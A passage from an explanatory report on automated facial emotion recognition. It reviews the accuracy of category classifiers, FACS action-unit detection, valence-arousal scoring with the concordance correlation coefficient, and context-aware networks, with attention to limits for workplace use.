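| AffectNet | 30 | 54 | 48 | 64 |
| RAF-DB | 53 | 55 | 83 | 93 |
| FER+ | 57 | 45 | 69 | 92 |
| SFEW | 27 | 34 | 33 | 62 |
| Aff-Wild2 | 32 | 33 | 63 | 71 |

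DeepFace correctly classified fewer than a third of the faces in three of the five sets. The comparison favours Wu and colleagues because they trained their network on images from all five sets, while OpenFace 3.0, for instance, learned expressions from AffectNet alone. But the first three columns are probably closer to what a buyer would experience, since classifiers aren't trained on the buyer's own staff.

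### What larger and more varied data has improved

Developers can argue that many of these failures come from narrow training data and that broader data has already reduced some of them. The clearest example is the gap between known collections. Wu and colleagues trained a single network on 693,158 images from nine collections. It matched or beat specialised networks on RAF-DB and FER+ and came within about a point of the best result they list for AffectNet. One program can therefore learn the labelling habits of several groups of annotators. *Evaluating Facial Expression Recognition Datasets for Deep Learning* also cites work in which training on several datasets improved results on others. How well the nine-collection network would do on a tenth is unknown, because Wu and colleagues tested it only on datasets that had also supplied training images.

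Unlabelled faces can also improve a classifier's accuracy. Georgiou and colleagues report that a video network scored 74.6 per cent on DFEW when it was first trained on a large collection of faces, compared with 70.6 per cent when it was first trained on a large collection of human actions. In another experiment, a network trained on RAF-DB averaged 58.8 per cent on five other datasets, and 66.1 per cent when it could also adapt to their unlabelled images. A company could adapt a network to pictures from its own cameras in the same way, but this would reduce its employees' privacy somewhat.

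Wang's results suggest that developers can fix much of the age gap. Wang retrained only the last layer of each network, which turns features into words, on photographs of 36 older people from the same database. The gap between young and older faces shrank to four points or less, compared with 11 to 21 points when the retraining used photographs of young people. The earlier layers had evidently extracted enough information from older faces, but the last layer was using it badly. Wang tested studio poses, so the results don't show whether the same retraining works for older people who are not posing.

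The improvements are largest for expressions that annotators agree about and that the network had been trained on too few examples of. Recognition of fear and disgust in ordinary video has improved much less. Since at least a large minority of the faces in AffectNet and RAF-DB are posed, good scores on those sets probably overstate performance on people who are not posing.

### Scoring software against what people say they felt

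The tests described so far used labels from viewers or from the instructions given to posers. Tcherkassof and Dupré instead recorded people during a task designed to cause emotions and asked them what they had felt. Then 1,383 viewers and Affdex, a commercial classifier, labelled the 232 videos. Both had low accuracy against the self-reports, and the link between the reported feelings and the expressions was weak.

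Matching people's own reports of what they felt is a harder test than matching annotators' labels, because the software needs information that may not be in the picture. An annotator and a program see the same face, so the program can learn to copy the annotator almost perfectly. The person who was filmed also knows what happened, what it meant to them and what they were trying to hide. Suppose viewers' labels match people's own reports half the time. Even a program that copied those viewers perfectly would score 100 per cent on a benchmark based on their labels but only 50 per cent against the reports.

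A developer can avoid that limit by training directly on self-reports, such as those in the Hume-Reaction benchmark, where people rated how strongly they felt each of seven reactions. Georgiou and colleagues list a program from 2025 whose video-only estimates had an average correlation of .53 with those ratings. Two programs from 2023 reached a little over .3, which is also the average correlation between feelings and canonical expressions in the meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols.

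The newer result is encouraging for developers, since a network that can use any facial movement may find more information than the canonical expressions contain. But a correlation of .53 accounts for only 28 per cent of the variation in what people reported. The program was also trained and tested on data from the same collection, and Georgiou and colleagues list no test of such a program on people from a different collection.

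## Coding facial movements instead of emotions

A program can also report which facial movements it detects without naming an emotion. Developers who take this approach use the action units of FACS, which replaced an earlier tool of Ekman's, the Facial Affect Scoring Technique. In *The History of the Facial Action Coding System (FACS)*, Ekman recalls that the anthropologist Wade Seaford showed him a facial movement that the earlier tool did not include. Ekman and Friesen then spent more than a year in front of a camera, trying to contract their facial muscles one at a time and describing how each contraction changed the face. They identified just over 40 action units and over 300 combinations of two.

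### What a FACS coder records

Coders watch a video in slow motion and frame by frame. For each action unit, they note when the movement starts (the onset), when it reaches its peak (the apex), how long the peak lasts, when it begins to fade and when it ends (the offset). They also score its intensity, usually on five levels from A to E, and note whether one side of the face moves more than the other. Three to five units often overlap.

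Ekman estimates that people need 75 to 100 hours to learn the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), followed by a test. He estimates that scoring one minute of video then takes 50 to 60 minutes, while Rosenberg, who trains coders, gives an average of 100 minutes in *FACS Background*. At Ekman's faster rate, a coder would need at least 400 hours to score video of one office worker's eight-hour day. Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues paid coders about €18 an hour for *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (2019). At that wage, coding the day would cost at least €7,200.

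Trained coders agree fairly well. *A psychometric evaluation of the Facial Action Coding System* (Sayette, Cohn and colleagues, 2001) found good to excellent agreement between two certified coders on which units appeared in spontaneous expressions, how strong they were and when they occurred. But certification does not guarantee agreement. When Scherer and colleagues tested 15 certified coders, they dropped three who agreed too little with the others. The 11 who did the coding had an average agreement of 0.75, where 1 is perfect. That figure covers only whether a unit was present, because the researchers consider agreement on timing very hard to reach.

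Two coders who disagree about a lowered brow can compare the frame with the manual's description, but there is no comparable check for annotators who disagree about whether a stranger is angry.

### An embarrassed smile, unit by unit

Suppose a student in a mock interview hears an insult and smiles. The times and intensities below are invented, but the order of the movements follows Keltner's description of embarrassment.

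| Code | Movement | Intensity | Onset (s) | Peak (s) | Offset (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Eyes turn down | C | 0.0 | 0.3–3.5 | 4.0 |
| 12 | Lip corners pull up | B | 0.5 | 1.2–2.4 | 3.4 |
| 24 | Lips press together | B | 1.0 | 1.4–2.6 | 3.2 |
| 52 | Head turns right | B | 1.1 | 2.0–4.2 | 5.6 |
| 54 | Head lowers | B | 1.3 | 2.2–4.5 | 6.0 |

A classifier that labels this expression "happy" is responding mainly to the second row. The full table also shows that the eyes dropped before the smile began, the lips pressed together during it, and the smile ended well before the head came back up. AU6 is missing, which means the cheeks did not visibly rise.

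The word "embarrassed" does not appear in the record. Anyone who wants to know what the student felt still has to infer it from the movements, and the students in Ambadar and colleagues' study mostly did not see such smiles as embarrassed.

### How software detects action units

A category classifier chooses one word from a list. An action-unit detector answers a separate yes-or-no question for each unit, usually by converting each raw score z_i into its own probability:

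p_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_i))

The program reports the unit as present if p_i is above a cut-off, often 0.5. Each probability depends only on its own raw score, so the probabilities do not have to add up to one as they do with softmax. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, while scores of −8, −9 and −10 all become less than 0.001. Softmax would give both sets the same probabilities. Because all the probabilities can be low, the program can report that it found no units.

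*OpenFace 3.0* (2025), a free toolkit, uses a network with a separate branch for each unit. Another layer lets the branches exchange information, because some units tend to occur together, such as raised cheeks and a smile. During training, mistakes on rare units count for more.

Training data is the main constraint, because people have to code it by hand. *UAU-Net* (2026) describes the two standard datasets. BP4D has about 140,000 frames of spontaneous expressions with labels for 12 units, and DISFA has 130,815 frames of people watching online videos, with labels for eight. The frames come from only 41 people in BP4D and 27 in DISFA, and neighbouring frames of one person are nearly identical. Wu and colleagues trained their 2026 toolkit on 1.2 million frames from six collections, though 87 per cent come from one, Aff-Wild2.

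### Scores by action unit

The table shows F1 scores, in per cent, for eight units. The first two columns of scores are for the best network overall in Wu and colleagues' toolkit. The third is from *Beyond the Fold* (Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), which tested a standard image network on BP4D+, a larger successor to BP4D. The last column gives the share of BP4D+ frames in which coders marked the unit.

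| Unit | Movement | BP4D | Aff-Wild2 | BP4D+ | Share of BP4D+ frames (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AU12 | Lip corners pulled up | 89 | 74 | 89 | 58 |
| AU10 | Upper lip raised | 85 | 75 | 90 | 65 |
| AU6 | Cheeks raised | 80 | 64 | 86 | 50 |
| AU1 | Inner brows raised | 61 | 54 | 45 | 10 |
| AU4 | Brows lowered | 59 | 57 | 33 | 6 |
| AU15 | Lip corners pulled down | 60 | 23 | 44 | 11 |
| AU23 | Lips tightened | 56 | 20 | 56 | 17 |
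| AU24 | Lips pressed together | 61 | 18 | 21 | 4 |

Software detects smiles well, but it often fails to detect the small lip movements that distinguish one smile from another. For the student in the interview, it would probably report AU12 and could easily miss AU24. The record would then show only a smile and a lowered head, and would lose much of its advantage over the label "happy".

Larger networks do not solve this. Wu and colleagues found that networks with over 300 million adjustable parameters did slightly worse than one with 86 million. They suggest that large networks fit the common units too closely, at the expense of the rare ones.

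Low F1 scores partly reflect how rare a unit is. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a program gives a higher score to a random frame with the unit than to a random frame without it. For AU24 (pressed lips) on BP4D+, the AUC was 0.87, although F1 was only 0.21. The network had learned much about what pressed lips look like, but its yes-or-no answers at a cut-off of 0.5 were poor.

Scores for rare units also depend on who is in the test group. Hinduja and colleagues randomly divided the people in BP4D+ into three groups, four times, and retrained the network each time. F1 for AU24 ranged from 0.10 to 0.32, and the margin of error averaged ±0.065 across all 12 units. The team points out that published scores on BP4D+ from 2021 to 2026 all lie between 0.627 and 0.668, so the ranking of the methods may be mostly luck. This somewhat overstates the problem, because the margin applies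 to one unit in one test group, while a published score averages over 12 units and several groups and should be steadier. But the gains of 0.01 or 0.02 that researchers often report as progress are still doubtful.

### The fall on new faces

Hinduja and colleagues also trained a network on four datasets and tested it on a fifth, repeating this until they had tested on all five. The GFT dataset contains recordings of people in groups, and the UNBC dataset contains recordings of patients with shoulder pain. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

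| Unit | BP4D | BP4D+ | DISFA | GFT | UNBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AU12, lip corners pulled up | 86 | 88 | 76 | 77 | 49 |
| AU6, cheeks raised | 80 | 85 | 59 | 74 | 42 |
| AU10, upper lip raised | 85 | 89 | not coded | 53 | 4 |
| AU4, brows lowered | 55 | 34 | 51 | 11 | 10 |

The network could detect smiles in most of the five places, but it detected lowered brows, the central movement of a scowl, poorly in two of them.

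Part of the fall in performance comes from the cut-off. Coders marked AU10 in 65 per cent of BP4D+ frames but 1 per cent of UNBC frames, so a cut-off that works where the movement is common produces mostly false alarms where it is rare. On average, F1 for AU10 fell by 0.47 on a new dataset, while AUC fell by 0.07. A buyer could recover some of the loss by having a certified coder score sample video from the place of use and adjusting the cut-off to match. An anger detector is harder to correct because no coder can score anger.

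The performance of ready-made tools varies widely from one dataset to the next. The *OpenFace 3.0* team reports F1 scores of 60 per cent on DISFA and 62 on BP4D, but Wu and colleagues got 73 and 28 when they ran the toolkit. The two teams may have tested different people or prepared the images differently. On Aff-Wild2, five free toolkits scored between 32 and 40 per cent. Wu and colleagues' own toolkit scored 53, but it had the advantage of having trained on other videos from that collection. Manokara and colleagues found similar trouble with commercial software when they checked FaceReader against a human coder.

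Some developers now use emotion labels to improve the detection of facial movements. *Bidirectional Learning of Facial Action Units and Expressions via Structured Semantic Mapping* (2026) describes a network trained at the same time on action units from BP4D and expression labels from film clips. On DISFA, which it had not seen, it did clearly better than a network trained on action units alone. Wu and colleagues likewise found that the output of an expression classifier improved their action unit detector more than any other addition, though only by 1.6 per cent. Using emotion labels this way weakens the case for movement coding. If a program reports a lowered brow partly because an expression classifier labels the face angry, the lowered brow is no longer independent evidence of anger.

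### Which movements go with reported feelings

Even if software detected facial movements accurately, it would still be unclear how much they reveal about feeling. Namba, Kabir and colleagues (2017) examined this in *Spontaneous Facial Actions Map onto Emotional Experiences in a Non-social Context*, using individual movements instead of whole expressions. Japanese students sat alone and watched film clips chosen to cause surprise, amusement, disgust or sadness, while the computer's camera secretly recorded them. After each clip, they rated 16 feelings from 0 to 8. Two people who did not know the hypothesis picked the most expressive moment in each of 116 recordings, and a certified coder scored it.

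Twelve units appeared often enough to analyse, and the ratings predicted only three of them. Students were more likely to raise their inner brows (AU1) when they felt more surprised, and their upper lips (AU10) when they felt more disgusted. Each extra point of disgust multiplied the odds of a raised upper lip by 2.65. Tightened eyelids (AU7) were associated with happiness, contempt and a lack of relief, which makes them hard to interpret. Reported feelings did not predict lowered brows or raised cheeks.

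Predicting feelings from movements worked better than predicting movements from feelings. Five action units each predicted at least one of nine feelings. Students who smiled rated their amusement about two points higher, and those who raised the upper lip rated their disgust about four points higher. The only movement that predicted sadness was tightening the lips (AU23), which basic emotion theorists usually assign to anger.

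This is some of the more encouraging evidence for reading feelings from movements, but the study is small. Only eight recordings showed AU23, and the analysis treated each student's four recordings as if they came from different people. None of the films was meant to cause anger or fear. The researchers recorded the students alone because company changes expressions, but most people whom an employer films are with others. Namba and colleagues suggest that the smile was a good guide to amusement because nobody else was there.

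### What actors do and what viewers infer

Scherer and colleagues recorded 20 professional actors in Munich, each enacting 13 emotions. For each one, the actors read a short scenario, tried to feel the emotion and expressed it in a brief burst while saying "aah". Coders then scored the 260 recordings.

Few movements were specific to one emotion. Actors lowered their brows in 82 recordings, but only nine of these (11 per cent) were of anger, compared with the 8 per cent expected by chance among 13 equally common emotions. Lowered brows were more common in sadness, fear and disgust than in anger. Smiles (AU12) indicated whether an emotion was pleasant far better than they indicated which emotion it was. Of the 122 recordings with a smile, 97 showed one of the six pleasant emotions, but only 18 showed happiness.

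The researchers then showed 126 of the clips, without sound, to 34 French-speaking viewers, who chose among nine emotions. The viewers picked the intended emotion 44 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 11 per cent. The action units explained 46 per cent of the variation in how often viewers chose "happiness" and 44 per cent for "sadness", which viewers inferred mostly from raised inner brows. For "anger" the units explained only 13 per cent, and only two of them mattered. Viewers were more likely to choose "anger" when the actor neither smiled nor raised the inner brows. Yet they recognised anger about as well as happiness, so they must have used something that the list of units left out, such as the speed of a movement or the way several combined. Scherer and colleagues suggest that there are many kinds of anger, from irritation to fury, and as many ways to show it.

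The actors were portraying emotions, so these results concern what an expression communicates. A person trying to hide a feeling may move their face quite differently.

### Turning the units back into six emotions

Buyers usually want to know the emotion, so products such as AFFDEX 2.0 convert combinations of action units into emotion scores. The simplest method is a table of patterns. Ekman and Friesen's predictions include one pattern each for anger, fear, sadness, disgust and happiness. Scherer and colleagues' recordings of actors allow a simple test of these patterns. An actor who showed a whole pattern must have shown every unit in it, so the number who showed its rarest unit is the most that could have shown the whole pattern.

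| Emotion | Predicted units | Rarest of these units | Actors who showed it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 6+12 | AU6, cheeks raised | 80 |
| Sadness | 1+4+15 | AU15, lip corners pulled down | 30 |
| Fear | 1+2+4+5+7+20+26 | AU20, lips stretched | 20 |
| Disgust | 9+15+16 | AU15 and AU16, lower lip pulled down | 15 |
| Anger | 4+5+7+23 | AU23, lips tightened | 0 |

A program that required the full pattern would have missed every actor portraying anger and at least 70 per cent of those portraying sadness. The test is a little unfair to the anger pattern, since it is hard to tighten the lips while saying "aah". But the meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols found that the full pattern is also rare in people who really feel the emotions.

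Developers can loosen the rules to accept part of a pattern, but the program will then accept more faces that show other emotions. With a strict rule, the student's smile in the interview would match nothing, because the cheeks did not rise. If a smile alone were enough, the program would report "happy". Even the strict rule would label many embarrassed people "happy", since embarrassed smiles often include raised cheeks.

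The conversion table therefore has the same weakness as a category classifier, but its labels are easier to challenge. A worker who disputes the label "angry" could ask which movements the program detected and what rule it used to classify them as anger. If it reported AU4, a coder could check the video for a lowered brow. The worker could accept that their brow lowered but argue that it did so because the sun was in their eyes.

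### Uses that need no emotion label

Movement coding is most useful when people want to know about the movement itself. A doctor treating facial palsy, a weakness that usually affects one side of the face, needs to know how far each corner of the mouth rises when the patient tries to smile, and whether that improves over the months. The patient's feelings do not affect the answer, so a posed smile is enough. FACS suits this purpose well because its coders already record differences between the two sides of the face. Animators also use the system, and Ekman lists Pixar and Disney among the studios that have studied it to make their characters' faces more realistic.

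Coding movements also helps researchers. Namba and colleagues found that tightened lips went with sadness. They could discover this only because their coder recorded the lips without deciding beforehand what they meant. They would have missed it in a dataset with the labels "sad" and "angry".

Pain is a harder case because it is a feeling, although doctors can often ask patients about it or compare their faces before and after treatment. Software that finds the relevant movements could help with patients who cannot speak, but current detectors do badly on people in pain. In Hinduja and colleagues' test, the scores for detecting lowered brows and a raised upper lip were lowest on the patients with shoulder pain. Wu and colleagues' toolkit, which judges directly from video whether someone is in pain, was right for 76 per cent of the clips in one laboratory dataset and 60 per cent in another.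 That is too low for a nurse to rely on when deciding who needs painkillers.

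## Rating pleasantness and activation instead of naming emotions

Action units describe facial movements without emotion words, but someone still has to work out from the movements what the person felt. Some developers also avoid emotion words but try to measure feeling, using software that scores each face on valence (pleasantness) and arousal (activation).

### Russell's circle

The usual map of the two scales comes from Russell's *A Circumplex Model of Affect* (1980). Russell argued that feelings form a circle, or circumplex, whereas most psychologists at the time treated them as six to twelve independent scales, such as sadness, anxiety and anger. Neighbours on the circle are similar, and feelings on opposite sides are opposites. Pleasure lies at 0 degrees, excitement at 45, arousal at 90, distress at 135, misery at 180, depression at 225, sleepiness at 270 and contentment at 315.

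Russell asked 36 students to sort 28 words under these eight headings, then calculated the average direction for each word. For "astonished", 17 students chose excitement, 18 arousal and one distress, which puts the word at 69.8 degrees. On a circle with a radius of 1, the valence of a word is the cosine of its angle and its arousal is the sine:

| Category | Russell's word | Angle (degrees) | Valence | Arousal |
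|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Happy | 7.8 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Surprise | Astonished | 69.8 | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| Sadness | Sad | 207.5 | −0.89 | −0.46 |

"Angry" falls at about 99 degrees, just on the unpleasant side of the top, and "afraid" is less than 20 degrees further round. Disgust was not among the 28 words.

Two other methods, grouping the words by similarity and rating each for pleasure and arousal, gave almost the same map. Students might share a mistaken idea of emotion, so Russell also had 343 students rate how well each word described their own feelings that day. Two dimensions accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in their answers, and three more added only 13 per cent. Part of the rest is probably noise, because ratings of single words are unreliable.

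The idea also has roots in research on faces. In 1952 the psychologist Schlosberg derived a circular arrangement of facial expressions from the mistakes people made when sorting them into categories.

Russell thought a disc was a better image than a circle, with neutral feeling at the centre and mild states close to it. Irritation can then lie in the same direction as anger but closer to the centre. States without names and mixtures of neighbouring states also have positions. The point halfway between "happy" and "astonished" has a valence of 0.67 and an arousal of 0.54, a reasonable place for delighted surprise.

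Mixtures of opposites are harder to represent. The midpoint between "happy" and "sad" has a valence of 0.05 and an arousal of −0.16, so someone who is both glad and sad at a farewell party is placed close to someone who feels little. The circle is based on the assumption that feeling good is the opposite of feeling bad, which Russell (2023) lists among the questions he has investigated.

### How observers supply the numbers

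Datasets collect these ratings in different ways. In AffectNet, each photograph has one rating on each scale. Wu and colleagues describe two sets of videos with ratings for every frame. AFEW-VA uses film clips and whole-number ratings from −10 to 10. For SEWA, a collection of video chats, five annotators from each culture rated the videos with a joystick as they watched, once for valence and once for arousal.

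The standard test uses Aff-Wild2, a collection of YouTube videos. *From Affect to Complex Behavior* (Kollias, Tzirakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that four experts rated 594 of the videos on scales from −1 to 1, covering almost three million frames of 584 people.

All these numbers are observers' impressions. An annotator who sees the embarrassed student smile at an insult will probably push the joystick towards "pleasant", which is the same mistake as labelling the smile "happy".

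### Scoring a curve against a curve

For each video, the software produces one curve for valence and one for arousal, and researchers compare each with the annotators' curve. An ordinary correlation only measures whether the two rise and fall together. The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) also measures whether they have the same level and range:

CCC = 2·s_xy / (s_x² + s_y² + (m_x − m_y)²)

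Here m_x and m_y are the averages of the ratings and predictions, s_x² and s_y² are their variances (how widely each is spread), and s_xy is their covariance (how much they vary together). The CCC is 1 if every prediction equals its rating and 0 if the two are unrelated.

Suppose annotators rate the valence of five frames and a program follows the trend perfectly but always predicts 0.2 too much.

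| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Prediction | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The ordinary correlation is 1. Both variances and the covariance are 0.02, and the squared difference between the averages is 0.04, so

CCC = 2 × 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.02 + 0.04) = 0.5

The penalty makes sense because the program scored no frames as unpleasant, while the annotators rated two as unpleasant. Predictions with the right average but half the range (−0.1 to 0.1) would score 0.8.

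The CCC also depends on how varied the test videos are. If the ratings ran from −0.6 to 0.6 instead, the same error of 0.2 would give a CCC of 0.9. A program that scores well on lively YouTube videos could therefore score much lower in an office where most faces stay close to neutral, even if its errors were no larger.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Research teams compare their programs in a recurring competition called Affective Behavior Analysis in-the-wild (ABAW). The table gives CCCs on Aff-Wild2. Teams can see the ratings of the development videos while they adjust their programs, but not those of the test videos. The baseline is a simple network supplied by the organisers.

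| Program | Videos | Valence | Arousal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner (face and voice) | Test | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 2025 baseline | Test | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 2026 winner (face, voice and scene) | Development | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 2026 winner's face-only version | Development | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| HSEmotion, 2026 (face only) | Development | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 2026 baseline | Development | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

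The 2025 figures are from *United we stand, Divided we fall* (2025), which describes the runner-up's program. The 2026 figures are from *Team RAS in 10th ABAW Competition* (Ryumina, Axyonov and colleagues, 2026), *HSEmotion Team at ABAW-10 Competition* (2026) and the organisers' page (ABAW, 2026).

Kollias and colleagues report only the average score across the two scales for the 2026 test videos. The winner scored 0.62, just above the previous year's 0.60. Ryumina and colleagues' face-only version scored 0.62 on the development videos but 0.54 on the test videos. The 0.54 is the better guide to how well the software would work with a camera and no microphone.

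Valence (pleasantness) scores are less stable than arousal (activation) scores. In *Interactive Multimodal Fusion with Temporal Modeling*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) retrained the 2025 winner on six different splits of the videos into training and validation sets. Its arousal score stayed between 0.62 and 0.67, but its valence score ranged from 0.37 to 0.60, so how well it rated pleasantness depended heavily on which people it was rating.

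### Problems the scales remove

Rating a face's valence (pleasantness) and arousal (activation) avoids having to fit it into one of six emotion categories. In the ABAW expression challenge, annotators could label a frame "other" if it showed something besides the six basic expressions or a neutral face, and they did so for 34 per cent of the labelled frames, more than for any other label. A category classifier can provide almost no useful information about those frames, while a program that rates valence and arousal can score all of them.

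Pleasantness and activation are also rated on continuous scales. *FIELDS* (2025), which describes a method for reconstructing faces in three dimensions, notes that continuous labels record intensity and category labels do not. A program using these scales can report that a driver's activation has been falling for ten minutes without deciding when "neutral" became "sleepy".

Rare categories also cause less trouble when software rates faces on two scales. Fear makes up 1.3 per cent of the frames in the expression challenge and disgust 1.6 per cent, and the winning program had a macro-F1 of only 0.39. With two scales, the network can learn something about all unpleasant, activated faces from a fearful frame. But if few people in the videos look terrified, the network still has few examples with ratings in that range, and mistakes there hardly affect a score calculated over three million frames.

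### Anger beside fear

Ratings of pleasantness and activation don't distinguish emotions that score alike on both. Huynh and colleagues found that the average angry face and the average fearful face in the Aff-Wild2 dataset have almost the same ratings. Posed expressions can also be hard to separate. In *Development of the Korean Facial Emotion Stimuli*, observers rated angry faces as slightly more unpleasant than fearful ones and no different from disgusted ones. The gap in pleasantness between anger and fear was 0.65 times the typical spread of the ratings, compared with 14.5 times for anger and happiness.

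Different emotions can get the same pleasantness and activation ratings, which matters when the right response depends on the emotion. A guard who sees "unpleasant and highly activated" on a screen doesn't know whether the person is about to attack someone or needs protection.

A third scale, dominance, could help. Russell and Albert Mehrabian found in 1977 that ratings of emotion words also differed in dominance, the sense of being in control, which is higher in anger than in fear. By 1980 Russell had come to think that dominance describes the causes and consequences of an emotion rather than the feeling itself. If he was right, an observer would need to know about the situation to rate dominance well, and a cropped image of a face doesn't show the situation.

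### Comparing the scores with people's own ratings

Tests of software scores against people's own ratings have given conflicting results. In *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships*, Shepelenko, Kosonogov and Shestakova (2026) showed 88 people pictures of dogs, let them donate money, and scored their faces with FaceReader. The software's valence (pleasantness) scores correlated with participants' own ratings at .87 among the 45 with nothing on their faces and at .46 among the 43 who wore electrodes. Its arousal (activation) scores did not correlate with their ratings.

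The correlation of .87 is far above the .30 in the meta-analysis of production studies, but it comes from only 45 people looking at one kind of picture. Subtracting the score each person had just before the picture appeared also brought the software's scores closer to the self-reports.

*Exploring effects of response biases in affect induction procedures* reports the opposite result. The study used pictures and music to put different groups of people into different moods, and found no correlation between participants' own valence ratings and FaceReader's. The paper notes that two earlier studies with better results had compared the same people in different moods. The software may therefore detect that one person looks more cheerful than a minute ago but fail to tell which of two people is happier, which is what an employer would need to know to rank staff by average valence.

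Software's arousal scores match people's own reports less well than its valence scores do, although arousal is the easier scale to predict in the ABAW competition. Shepelenko and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which FaceReader's arousal score tracked how unpleasant a picture seemed to people more closely than how activated they felt.

Research on speech shows the same pattern. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained programs on observers' ratings of podcasts and tested them on 273 recorded monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings. One program's arousal ratings had a concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) of 0.48 with observers' ratings of the monologues, but 0.03 with the speakers' own ratings. For valence, most programs had a CCC between 0.26 and 0.34 with the speakers' ratings. The observers did no better, with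 a CCC of 0.30 for valence and −0.04 for arousal.

The programs did much better when speakers talked about something personally important, with a CCC of up to 0.8 for valence. But the researchers used a language model to label what was important and checked only a tenth of its labels by hand. They did not test facial expressions, so the results may not apply to them.

Timing may explain part of the mismatch between people's faces and the feelings they report. *Saliency-guided Emotion Modeling* (2025) compared facial action units with the valence and arousal that people reported after watching videos. Smiles went with pleasant ratings, and raised inner brows and wrinkled noses went with unpleasant ones, but the faces did not always match the ratings. The paper attributes this to participants giving one rating at the end of each video, while their faces changed throughout.

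### Combined and graded labels

Other researchers keep the emotion words but allow more than one at a time. *Evaluating human perceptions of android robot facial expressions* describes 21 categories defined by Du and colleagues, including compound expressions such as "happily surprised" and "angrily surprised". Those two can look alike around the eyes and differ around the mouth, but a classifier with only the word "surprise" would put them in the same category. Earlier ABAW competitions included a challenge on compound expressions. But pairing the six emotion words still leaves out some emotions, such as embarrassment.

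A label distribution keeps the annotators' disagreement instead of settling it by a vote. Suppose six of ten annotators call a face surprised, three afraid and one happy. The usual method records "surprise" and trains the network to raise that one probability towards 1. With a distribution, the target is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and training minimises

L = −(d_1·log p_1 + d_2·log p_2 + … + d_K·log p_K)

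where d_k is the share of annotators who chose word k and p_k is the network's probability for it. L is smallest when every p_k equals d_k, so the network learns to report how divided people would be. Developers could also use the quarter of DFEW's film clips that have no agreed label.

The distribution of ratings is useful for valence too. If five annotators rate an embarrassed smile at 0.4 and five others rate it at −0.4, the average is 0, the same as for a blank face. Kollias and colleagues mention a new method, *Beyond the Mean*, that predicts the spread of the ratings as well as their average. A user could tell from a wide spread that the face is ambiguous, but not which annotators were right.

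People can also rate each emotion separately on a scale. For one task in the 2026 competition, people imitated an emotional video and then scored it from 0 to 1 for admiration, amusement, determination, empathic pain, excitement and joy. The organisers' baseline reached an average correlation with those scores of only .09 using the picture and .24 using the sound.

### Are two scales too few?

Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner argue that six categories and two scales are both too few. They collect ratings on many emotion words and calculate how many separate dimensions it takes to explain them. *Semantic Space Theory* reports that emotional experience and expression blend more than 20 kinds of emotion, without the sharp boundaries that basic emotion theory expects. It also argues that concepts such as "anger" matter more than valence and arousal to how people experience and recognize emotion.

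The largest test on faces, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, used 45,231 recordings of people reacting to 2,185 videos, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan. The participants' reports of their feelings had 21 dimensions, and their facial movements predicted at least 12 of them. This is stronger evidence than ratings of strangers' photographs because the participants described their own feelings. If the finding is right, a program that reports only pleasantness and activation misses information in the face.

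In a related study, *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, 21 of 28 kinds of expression had very similar meanings across cultures, and the meanings changed smoothly from one expression to the next.

Constructionists object that the choice of emotion words affects the results. Barrett had raised this objection to the labels in Cowen's study of six million videos, and it also applies to self-reports if people describe their feelings with emotion words that researchers supply. Russell's account of emotion concepts offers another explanation for the smooth changes. He argues that calling an event "anger" means noticing that it resembles a familiar script for anger, and resemblance comes in degrees. If so, blends and gradients would appear whether or not anger is a distinct state.

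The objection weakens the claim that there are 21 kinds of emotion more than it weakens the finding about faces, since the vocabulary alone cannot make facial movements predict what people report. But the study also found "massive individual differences" in what people experienced, so its predictions may still be poor for any one person.

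## Adding the scene, the voice and the words

A program that rates pleasantness or describes a face with a blend of emotion words still receives only a picture of the face. People judging an expression usually have more information, and their answers change with what surrounds the face. Developers have therefore built context-aware systems, which also process the person's body, the scene, the voice or a transcript of the speech.

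### Two branches and a combining stage

*Context-Aware Emotion Recognition Networks* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes CAER-Net, whose basic design most later systems keep. One neural network branch receives the cropped face. The other receives the whole frame with the face blanked out, because in trials without the blanking that branch relied on the face too. A small network gives each branch a raw score, and softmax turns the two scores into weights. For example, raw scores of 1 for the face and 0 for the context give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The system multiplies each branch's features by its weight, joins the two sets and passes them to a final layer that chooses the label. If the face is blurred or turned away, the small network can give it a lower score, which makes the scene count for more. Systems that also use sound or a transcript add a branch for each.

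### The first datasets with surroundings

A system that uses the scene can't be trained on cropped faces alone. The EMOTIC dataset, which first appeared in 2017, shows people in whole scenes. *Context Based Emotion Recognition using EMOTIC Dataset* (Kosti, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020) describes the expanded version, which has 34,320 people in 23,571 images. Crowd workers marked what they thought each person was feeling, choosing as many as they liked of 26 categories, including embarrassment. More than a quarter of the people's faces are partly hidden or very blurred, so face-only software could do little with them. The workers agreed only modestly, with an average kappa of about 0.3.

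Lee and colleagues built the CAER dataset from 79 television shows. It has 13,201 clips, each labeled with one of the six basic emotions or neutral, and a set of about 70,000 still images called CAER-S. The annotators listened to the audio as they labeled, so some labels may depend on tone of voice, which a program trained only on the images never receives.

### What each source contributes

Developers measure how much a source of information adds by removing it and testing the system again. On the CAER clips, the full system was right 77.0 per cent of the time, compared with 74.1 per cent for the face branch alone and 71.9 per cent for the branch given the clips with the face blanked out.

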